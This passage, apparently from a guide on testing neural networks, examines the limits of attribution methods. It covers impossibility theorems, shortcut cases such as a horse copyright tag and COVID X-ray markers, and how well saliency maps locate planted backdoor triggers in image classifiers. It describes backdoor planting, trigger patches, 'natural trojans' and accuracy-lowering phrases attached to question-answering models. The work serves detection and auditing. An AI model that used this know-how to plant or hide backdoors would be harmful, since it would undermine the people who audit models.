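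### What a tester may conclude

If a method fails the test, the tester should not use its maps, displayed in the same way, as evidence of what this model has learned, because an untrained network would have produced much the same picture. The method may still be useful for other tasks, and the failure does not show whether the model is safe.

Passing the randomisation test shows at most that the map depends on the weights in some way, and even random noise can pass. Planting a backdoor may also alter the weights far less than randomising them does, so a method can pass and still draw nearly the same map for a clean model and a backdoored one. If a trustworthy copy of the model exists, comparing its maps with the suspect model's is a more relevant test. The tester should use the same images and display settings as in the investigation, and include a noise map to see how an uninformative method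 would score.

Neither result by itself supports any of the four security conclusions. A map that passes can suggest which part of an input caused the output, but the tester still has to change that part and see whether the output changes.

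## What attribution scores cannot tell about changed inputs

A saliency map can depend on every weight in a model and still be a poor guide to what happens when the input changes. Consider two models with a single input $t$. Model A is $F(t) = t$. Model B rises three times as fast at first and then falls:

$$F(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{if } t \le 1/2, \\ 2 - t & \text{if } t > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

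Both models return 0 at the baseline $t = 0$ and 1 at $t = 1$. With only one feature, completeness assigns the whole difference to it, so Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and every other complete method give $t$ a score of 1 in both models. But if $t$ rises from 1 to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.9. If these were malware detectors that raise an alarm at outputs of 0.95 or more, both would raise it at $t = 1$, but an attacker could evade B, and not A, by increasing $t$ to 1.1. A tester could not learn this from the identical scores.

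A score of zero is no easier to interpret. Suppose model C returns $2t$ up to $t = 1/2$ and $2 - 2t$ after it. Its output is 0 at both $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, so $t$ scores 0, just as it would in a model that ignores $t$. But lowering $t$ from 1 to 0.9 raises C's output from 0 to 0.2.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs of models exist for a very wide range of questions about changed inputs. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. They define completeness for a baseline $X$ drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$, which includes a single fixed baseline as a special case:

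$$\sum_j \phi_j = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,F(X).$$

Linearity means that when a model is a sum of one-variable functions, $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, the method gives feature $j$ the same score in $F$ as in $f_j$ alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the usual form of SHAP, which fills in absent features with values from background data.

The tester wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ stays within a window of $\delta$ either side of its current value $x_j$. The theorem needs two conditions. First, the baseline must sometimes fall outside this window, as a black baseline does for any bright pixel when $\delta$ is small. Second, for any behaviour the tester wants to detect inside the window, the class of possible models must include models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough networks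 of units that compute $\max(0, t)$ meet this condition because they can reproduce any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces.

Now suppose a tester has some rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls as $x_j$ increases. The rule may include coin tosses. Let $p$ be its probability of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and $q$ the same for falling models. The theorem says that

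$$p + q \le 1.$$

A tester who tossed a coin instead of using the scores would get $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. The same bound holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as a flat response and a steep one.

The proof generalises models A and B, using a model that depends on feature $j$ alone, $F(x) = f(x_j)$. By linearity and completeness, the score of feature $j$ is $f(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f(X_j)$ and every other feature scores 0. Let $f$ rise inside the window and continue outside it as a straight line whose slope we can choose. Since the baseline sometimes lies outside the window, changing the slope can move $\mathbb{E} f(X_j)$ to any value, and some slope makes the score of feature $j$ exactly 0. The same construction works for an $f$ that falls inside the window, so both models have all scores equal to 0. If the tester's rule returns "rising" with probability $r$ when all scores are 0, it is right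 with probability $r$ on the first model and $1 - r$ on the second. Since $p$ and $q$ are worst-case probabilities, $p \le r$ and $q \le 1 - r$, which gives the bound.

This is a worst-case result. It shows that a tester who knows nothing about the model beyond its class has no guarantee of doing better than chance, but it does not show that the scores mislead on any particular network.

### Shortcuts and zero scores

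To judge whether a disease classifier uses a watermark on an X-ray, a tester needs to know whether the output responds to the watermark's pixels. The theorem implies that low scores on those pixels do not show that the classifier ignores them. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's outcome measure.

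Such criteria are either on or off, and the theorem strictly requires features with more than a few possible values, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. If both features are on in the input and off in the baseline, switching a feature on adds 1 to the output when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so both Shapley values are 0. But switching off either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Many malware detectors use on-off features, such as whether a program calls a certain system function.

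High scores can also mislead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give non-zero scores to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose the brightness of a road sign in a photograph is $x_1 = y + u$, where $y$ is what the model should predict and $u$ is the daylight. A patch of sky shows only the daylight, so its brightness is $x_2 = u$. The model $F = x_1 - x_2$ predicts $y$ exactly. With a baseline of zero, the sky scores $-u$, although the label cannot be predicted from the sky alone.

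The score is faithful, because the model does use the sky. A tester who called the sky a shortcut would still be wrong, because a shortcut has to predict the label in the training data, and the sky does not. Changing the sky and running the model again would not reveal the mistake, because the output would change. The tester has to check whether the sky predicts the label in the training data.

### Results on average and on trained networks

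Bilodeau and colleagues also show that scores can fail on average over simple models, not only in the worst case. Let $F(t) = at^2 - t$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score at $t = 1$ is $0.36a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds about 2.78. The slope there is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds 0.5. The score has the wrong sign when $a$ is between these two values, which happens about 31 percent of the time. Their general result puts the error rate between 25 and 50 percent for a family of such models, but the proof relies on the unstated assumption that the baseline averages zero. With a fixed baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree only about 2 percent of the time.

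Their experiments used eight datasets. Five were tables of numbers, including credit applications and chemical measurements of wine. The others were MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks and drew 20 test examples. They measured each network's true behaviour by moving one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. Then they tested whether attribution scores predicted which direction gave the higher output and whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature.

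SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly did so on images. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of minimum feature values generally worked better than one of zeros, though both were often near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues plot error rates at 40 thresholds but give no AUC values, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are. The image experiments changed single pixels, ten per image, while a tester usually wants to know about a whole sticker or watermark, so they are weak evidence about scores added up over a region.

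### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. They work out what this costs for one question: can increasing $m$ chosen features, each by at most $\delta$, raise the output by $\varepsilon$ or more? They assume that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any feature. The tester draws $n$ random settings of the $m$ features, runs the model on each, and looks for any rise. If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at one setting, it must rise at least a little at every setting within $\varepsilon/L$ of it, so a random draw has a reasonable chance of landing close enough. Their formula for the probability of detecting the rise is

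$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{m}\right)^{n}.$$

For a single feature with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a probability above 90 percent. For ten features, the formula requires about 22,000 queries, which Bilodeau and colleagues round to 20,000.

The formula underestimates the number of queries needed if the rise occurs only when all ten features are near their maximum, because most of the surrounding region then lies outside the permitted range. The chance per draw falls from $0.4^{10}$ to $0.2^{10}$, and the tester needs about 22 million queries. A regular grid avoids this problem. Three evenly spaced values per feature make $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ settings, and one of them is always close enough to detect the rise.

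A sticker of 10 by 10 pixels would need a grid of $3^{100}$ settings, too many to run. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no query strategy does much better in the worst case. An ordinary network may also have a very large $L$, so its output could jump at a setting the tester never tries.

Testing one particular change, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, takes much less computation, with only one run per sign. If the square does not change the model's answer on any of 300 randomly chosen signs, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it changes the answer on fewer than about 1 percent of such signs. That result does not extend to a green square, or to a yellow one in another corner.

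Attribution can still help a tester choose which changes to try. The theorem limits what the tester can conclude from scores alone, but if the tester checks a suggested change with a query, a bad suggestion wastes only that query. To find out whether the scores are worth computing, the tester can compare regions chosen by score with the same number chosen at random. A successful query supports the conclusion that this part of this input caused the output, however the tester found that part.

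### Which models and methods escape the theorem

Some models do not meet the theorem's conditions. For a linear model, every method in the experiments recovers the model's response to a changed input exactly. Training may also produce networks much simpler than their architecture allows. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest this is why gradients did better on tables than on images. A tester who suspects tampering cannot rely on this simplicity, because an attacker may have built the model to be unusual.

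The theorem also does not apply if the change reaches the baseline. In models A and B, the score of 1 correctly gives the drop in output when $t$ goes from 1 to 0. This no longer holds when features interact. For example, two identical stickers can each have a positive Shapley value although removing only one changes nothing. The theorem does not cover the version of SHAP that fills in absent features according to their correlation with the others, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result.

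The theorem does not cover attribution methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and Grad-CAM. The gradient distinguishes model A, where it is 1, from model B, where it is −1. If the gradient is not zero, it correctly predicts the direction of the output's change for a small enough change in the input, but how small depends on the model. A model that is flat at $x$ but has a sharp spike a thousandth of a unit away has a gradient of 0 at $x$, the same as a constant model.

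*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this point. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible decisions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. More precisely, the explanation must have a positive probability of reducing the number of ways that the remaining candidate models could label a random sample of inputs. If the tester knows only that the model is differentiable, the gradient is uninformative, because a smooth function can have any given value and gradient at $x$ and still produce any pattern of labels at finitely many other points. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The paper extends its negative results to explanations of any finite number of inputs.

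The same explanations become informative for simpler models. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when $F$ is positive, and $F(x) = 0.1$ with slope 1 in some feature. If the tester also knows that the second derivative in that feature never exceeds 1 in size, then increasing the feature by $h$ gives an output of at least

$$0.1 + h - \tfrac{1}{2}h^2,$$

which is positive for every $h$ up to 0.5. No increase of that size can flip the decision, and the tester could not have known this from the prediction alone. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. That result does not automatically carry over to malware detectors that add up hundreds of shallow trees, because the sum can be far more complicated than any one of them.

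Counterfactual explanations, which present a changed input that gets a different decision, have a similar limit. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, for continuous models, these explanations are uninformative about other inputs unless they come with a guarantee that the decision is stable nearby. A counterfactual still correctly gives the model's decision for the one input it presents.

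### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Testers often reduce scores to a ranking of the most important features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that correlated features make such rankings unreliable in a different way. They want a ranking to be faithful, meaning that it follows the model's own scores; stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model; and complete, meaning that it has no ties. This last property has nothing to do with the completeness of attribution scores. (They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since Integrated Gradients has both.)

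The proof starts from two features that carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first feature, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say the first. If the ranking is stable, it places the first feature higher for both models, so it is not faithful to the second model. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The core result assumes only that two such models exist, but their results about particular model types and about averaging need further assumptions.

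Whether such models exist depends on the data and the training. In a breast cancer dataset, a tumour's "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98. The order of these two features' SHAP scores flipped 48 percent of the time across 50 tree-based models trained with different random seeds. In a dataset of consumer loans, three correlated pairs of features never changed order, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had at least one correlated pair whose order flipped more than 10 percent of the time. A training procedure with no random element gives the same ranking on every run unless the data or settings change.

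As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the absolute SHAP scores over many retrained models and declaring a tie when two averages are too close to separate. On synthetic data, averaging over 25 models reduced ranking flips between correlated features from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. The tie rule is essential because the averages of two perfectly interchangeable features still differ by chance, so a forced ranking would flip half the time.

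The flip rate for the breast cancer pair fell more slowly, from 45 percent for single models to 30 percent for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero is not convincing, because there were only 50 models to average and, by Caraker and colleagues' own formula, it takes about 120 to bring the rate down to 5 percent.

An average over retrained models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but a security tester has to assess one finished model. If the tester retrains on clean data, none of the retrained models will contain the supplied model's backdoor. The theorem matters more when a tester compares a suspect model with a clean copy trained separately. If attribution scores rank correlated features differently in the two models, the difference is not evidence of tampering until the tester has retrained the clean model several times and seen how much the order varies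 by chance.

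## Shortcuts found by attribution and confirmed by changing the input

Attribution scores guarantee little about changed inputs, but a tester can use them to decide which change to try. In some of the best-known successes of attribution, a heat map highlighted a part of the input that should not have mattered, and researchers then edited that part and ran the model again. Researchers call a model that relies on such a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions and do arithmetic. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

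### A copyright tag on pictures of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the picture statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures with an object above pictures without it. On horses, the two had nearly the same average precision, with 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier.

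In heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's scores fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's scores were concentrated over a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

The researchers then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. The network served as a control, showing that the horse was still recognisable without the tag. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These tests on individual pictures do not show how often such edits change the classifier's output.

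Looking through heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. Their spectral relevance analysis shrinks all the maps for a category to the same size and groups similar ones, so a person only has to look at a few groups. The horse maps fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, with upright pictures in one and wide pictures in the other.

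The same analysis exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network takes only square pictures, so the software filled out oblong ones by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the output. People had already inspected the heat maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this shortcut.

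### Questions that the models barely used

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to three question-answering models. The first answered questions about photographs and was right 61.1 percent of the time. For its baseline, they used the same photograph with an empty question, so the attribution scores divided only the question's contribution among its words.

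The model correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Few of the words had high attribution scores, and the model still answered "very" when asked how *spherical* the bricks were. Across many questions, words such as "what", "how" and "there" tended to have the highest scores, while nouns often scored very low.

To measure the problem, they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the model kept more than half of its accuracy. It also kept 44.3 percent of its accuracy with no question at all, which makes the first result less striking. In a more informative test, they took the questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with an unrelated, low-scoring noun, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The answer stayed the same in 75.6 percent of cases.

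They also wrote harmless opening phrases out of words that tended to score highly, and compared them with phrases made of low-scoring words.

| Phrase placed before every question | Words chosen for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High scores | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High scores | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High scores | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low scores | 51.3% |
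| "answer this" | Low scores | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low scores | 49.8% |

The high-scoring phrases are longer on average, which could account for some of the difference. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the first lowers the model's accuracy by 28.6 percentage points, while the second lowers it by 11.3. If a question counts as correct only when the model gets it right with all three phrases in a group, accuracy is 19 percent for the high-scoring phrases and 46.9 percent for the others.

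The second model, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations, and was right 33.5 percent of the time. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the attribution showed that the word "gold" led it to choose the operation "first", which picks the top row. The answer was correct only because the table happened to list the nations in order. On altered versions of the tables, accuracy fell to 23 percent. Adding two phrases made of words that triggered irrelevant operations lowered accuracy to 5.6 percent, and adding four lowered it to 3.3 percent. With two control phrases, accuracy was 27.1 percent.

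The third model answered questions about a paragraph of text. Earlier researchers had tried to fool such models by adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph, and Mudrakarta and colleagues checked whether attribution could predict which attempts would work. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 37 percent when the added sentence left out a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 60 percent otherwise. The scores were a fair but far from reliable guide to which words an attacker should include.

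### Chest X-rays and the markers beside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. Their negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, and their positive examples were 408 images gathered from scientific publications and websites, as was done for several of the published models. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

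The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost about half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The loss persisted with simpler models and when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. A shortcut was the most likely explanation, but the drop in performance did not show what the shortcut was.

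To find out, they used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, arrows drawn on published figures, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

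The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 (the natural logarithm of the odds) fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. That rise multiplied the odds by about a million ($e^{13.85} \approx 1{,}040{,}000$).

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and computed

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{n + 1},$$

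where $n$ is the number of random patches and $r$ is how many of them had a larger effect than the marker. The reported values, 0.000999 for the positive image and 0.005 for the negative one, correspond to $r = 0$ and $r = 4$. In the positive image no random patch mattered as much as the marker, and in the negative image only four did. A similar test with the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive images, gave a rise of 6.57 when the researchers moved them to the top corners of a negative image. Again only four of 1,000 random patches did more.

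These p-values compare places within particular images, so they are good evidence that the marker drove the output in those images, but they don't show how often markers determine the output across patients.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the side markers and the brightness of the borders. This method can reveal broader differences between the two sets of images than a saliency map can, but the classifier may use only some of those differences.

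A good result in Spain would not have ruled out shortcuts either. The positive and negative X-rays there differed in patient position in much the same way, so a model could have used that shortcut at the new hospitals and scored well. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

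### Models with planted bugs

Researchers have little reason to publish heat maps that revealed no fault, so published successes do not show how often attribution misses one. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and tested 15 attribution methods on them.

| Bug | How the researchers created it | What the maps showed |
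|---|---|---|
| Background shortcut | Put all training birds against sky and all dogs in a bamboo forest | High scores on the background |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10 percent of the training labels | Much the same map for a mislabelled picture as with the correct label |
| Lost weights | Reset trained weights to random values | No clear change for guided backpropagation, deconvolution and some forms of LRP |
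| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to models trained on digits, animals or general photographs | Often a similar-looking map, though most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

The model had certainly learned the background shortcut, because it told sky from bamboo with 97 percent accuracy in pictures with no animal. The attribution maps revealed this only moderately well when compared with an ideal map that assigned all importance to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity to that map between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second reference, and VarGrad, one of the two poor variants, reached 0.98. But the second reference was built partly from the method's own map of the empty background, so it mostly tests whether adding an animal changes the map. The first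 comparison is therefore better evidence of whether the maps reveal the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. For the model with the background shortcut, the median rating was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3, the same as for a normal model, with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway.

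### When the tester does not know what to look for

In those experiments the researchers knew which shortcut they had planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder situation. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave one class $j$ in the training data a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then measured how strongly each model relied on the artefact:

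$$\Pr\big[\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the artefact added} \,\big|\, \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it}\big].$$

A model counted as reliant if this probability was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class. The measurement does not use attribution, but the tester must already have the artefact.

They compared heat maps by structural similarity. These are some of the results for the hospital tag:

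| Comparison | Hands, gradient | Hands, Integrated Gradients | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Reliant model's map against normal model's map, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

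The maps highlighted the tag for both reliant and normal models. In the dog pictures, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the model did not rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the model relies on it. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

The bottom row is about a tester who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a tester. The numbers do not quite establish this, since a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak on their own scale, so the maps of the two models differed a good deal. They did not compare two normal models with different random starting weights, whose maps might differ just as much. The conclusion is probably still right for a person working by eye, who would rarely have a normal model for comparison and would not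 know what the differences meant.

Their study of 200 people also supports this. Among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 3 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group to reject the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which tests a concept that the user names and so let them test for the shortcut directly.

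Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heat maps can contain information about an unknown shortcut that people fail to see. As the shortcut, they planted a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture. For each artefact they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single Integrated Gradients map which kind of model it came from. On maps from 60 models not used in its training, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time for pictures of simple flat shapes and about 99 to 100 percent for three-dimensional ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well on pictures that contained no artefact and belonged to classes the shortcut did not affect, although the maps showed nothing obvious to a human eye.

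The finding about the maps is real, but the shortcut was unknown only in a limited sense. The classifier had learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the same artefact it was looking for, and the experiment does not show that the classifier would recognise a different artefact. The pictures were also very simple. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions more generally that results from such test setups might not carry over to real use.

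The three historical cases were easier because the researchers had inputs that contained the shortcut. With one horse picture in five tagged, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones include no tag is $0.8^n$, so 14 pictures have a better than 95 percent chance of including at least one tag. If the tester's pictures contain no tags, looking at more of them does not help.

The tag's small size and distinctness also mattered. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the output and a complete attribution method spreads this evenly over the pixels involved. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each pixel of a 20 by 20 pixel tag gets 1/400. If an artefact covers the whole picture, each pixel gets 1/50,176, which is about 125 times less and easily lost among the other scores. Making the heat map's colours stronger would not solve the problem, because the map shows where the model is sensitive but not which property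 of that area matters. If the background is bright in the heat map, the model could be responding to blur, colour or the scenery.

Diffuse shortcuts may be easier to find in the training data than in the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a model can separate the COVID-positive images in a dataset from the COVID-negative ones, the property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

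### Learned shortcuts as ready-made triggers

Ordinary training can leave a model with a shortcut that works like a backdoor, so an attacker does not need to plant one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such shortcuts "natural trojans" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Their example is a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They conclude that attackers can potentially exploit natural trojans just like planted triggers, which makes the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear.

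The horse tag fits this description, because anyone who noticed it could have copied it onto another picture to make the Fisher vector classifier report a horse. The reliance score from the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues measures this danger. It is the same quantity that backdoor researchers call the attack success rate, so a score above 0.85 means that adding the artefact would move more than 85 percent of eligible images into the attacker's chosen class. Some shortcuts are harder to exploit. An outsider could paste a tag in a few seconds but would find it much harder to control how patients stand in front of an X-ray machine.

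In all three cases, attribution suggested which part of the input was responsible, and the edits confirmed it for the inputs that the researchers changed. The evidence for a general weakness is strongest for the question-answering models, because Mudrakarta and colleagues tested their changes on whole validation sets and compared them with control phrases. None of this evidence could show tampering, since even the innocent origin of the horse tag became clear only from the training pictures. Finding no shortcut in the heat maps also does not show that a model has none, because the people who looked through the maps for all 20 PASCAL categories missed the aeroplane shortcut even though the maps contained evidence of it.

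## Locating a known backdoor trigger in an image

In the horse tag and X-ray marker cases, researchers could confirm that a highlighted region mattered, but they could not tell what a heat map had missed, because nobody had a complete list of what the model used. A planted backdoor solves much of this problem. Suppose a researcher trains a network to label any picture containing a smiley emoji "bullfrog", then pastes the emoji onto a picture of a car that the network had labelled correctly. If the label changes to "bullfrog", the pasted pixels caused the change, because nothing else in the picture is different. A good heat map for "bullfrog" should be bright on the emoji and dark elsewhere, and a program can score any number of maps against that pattern without a human judge.

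The trigger's known location is only an approximate answer key for an attribution map. If the trigger is an emoji, the network may respond only to its mouth, while the scoring program checks whether the map highlights every pasted pixel. Some triggers also work only on one kind of picture. If a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but has no effect on other objects, the wallet is part of the cause too.

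### Captum's methods against an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted triggers in a ResNet-50 by training it further on ImageNet photographs, some of them altered. Four of the triggers were patches: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8 percent of a 224 by 224 picture, and appeared in one of every 3,000 training pictures. The researchers varied the patches' positions and colours and blurred their edges so that the network could not just learn to react to a sharp border. The patches made the network answer with the chosen class in 92 to 98 percent of cases.

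The researchers planted the same patches in a VGG-19, then ran Captum's attribution methods on 100 triggered pictures. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. They report testing 16 methods, but their appendix names only 15, nine gradient-based and six perturbation-based. They used an edge detector for comparison. A map that does no better adds little to what a tester could learn about the trigger's position from the picture's outlines.

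Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation (which swaps a feature's values between pictures), LIME and sampled Shapley values beat it modestly on average. The other nine methods, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Guided Grad-CAM, did not beat it on average.

A low correlation does not always mean that a map missed the patch. Suppose the patch fills a fraction $p$ of the picture, and a map is 1 on a fraction $q$ of the patch's pixels and 0 everywhere else. Its correlation with the mask is

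$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q\,(1-p)}{1-pq}}.$$

If the network responds to only a quarter of the patch and the map highlights exactly that quarter, the correlation $r$ is 0.48. Negative scores can lower it further. A map that gives half of the patch's pixels a score of 1, the other half −1 and the background 0 has a correlation of zero, even though it outlines the patch perfectly. By default, Captum returns absolute values for the plain gradient but signed scores for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. This may partly explain why the plain gradient, the simplest of the three, did best.

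### How patch size and position change the results

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven attribution methods on 36 backdoored networks built on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the networks had one target class and a grey square as the trigger. The square was 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and appeared either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture.

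For each map, they drew the smallest rectangle $B'$ that contained all the edges a program found in the map, and compared it with the rectangle $B$ around the true trigger:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area of } B \cap B'}{\text{area of } B \cup B'}.$$

They also replaced the pixels inside $B'$ with those of the original picture and counted how often the network returned to the correct label. They call this the recovering rate. These are some of their results for the grey square, with overlap first and recovery second:

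| Network, position, width | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, corner, 20 | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| VGG-16, corner, 60 | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.60 |
| VGG-16, random, 20 | 0.53 / 0.92 | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.93 |
| VGG-16, random, 60 | 0.47 / 0.84 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.42 / 0.68 |
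| ResNet-50, random, 20 | 0.27 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, random, 60 | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.43 / 0.69 |

No method is best throughout, and a method can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For the small square at random positions, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 has an overlap of only 0.17 and a recovery of 0.97, because its rectangle covers the whole trigger but is far too large. A high recovery rate alone does not show that a map is precise, since a rectangle around the entire picture would restore the original completely and score even higher.

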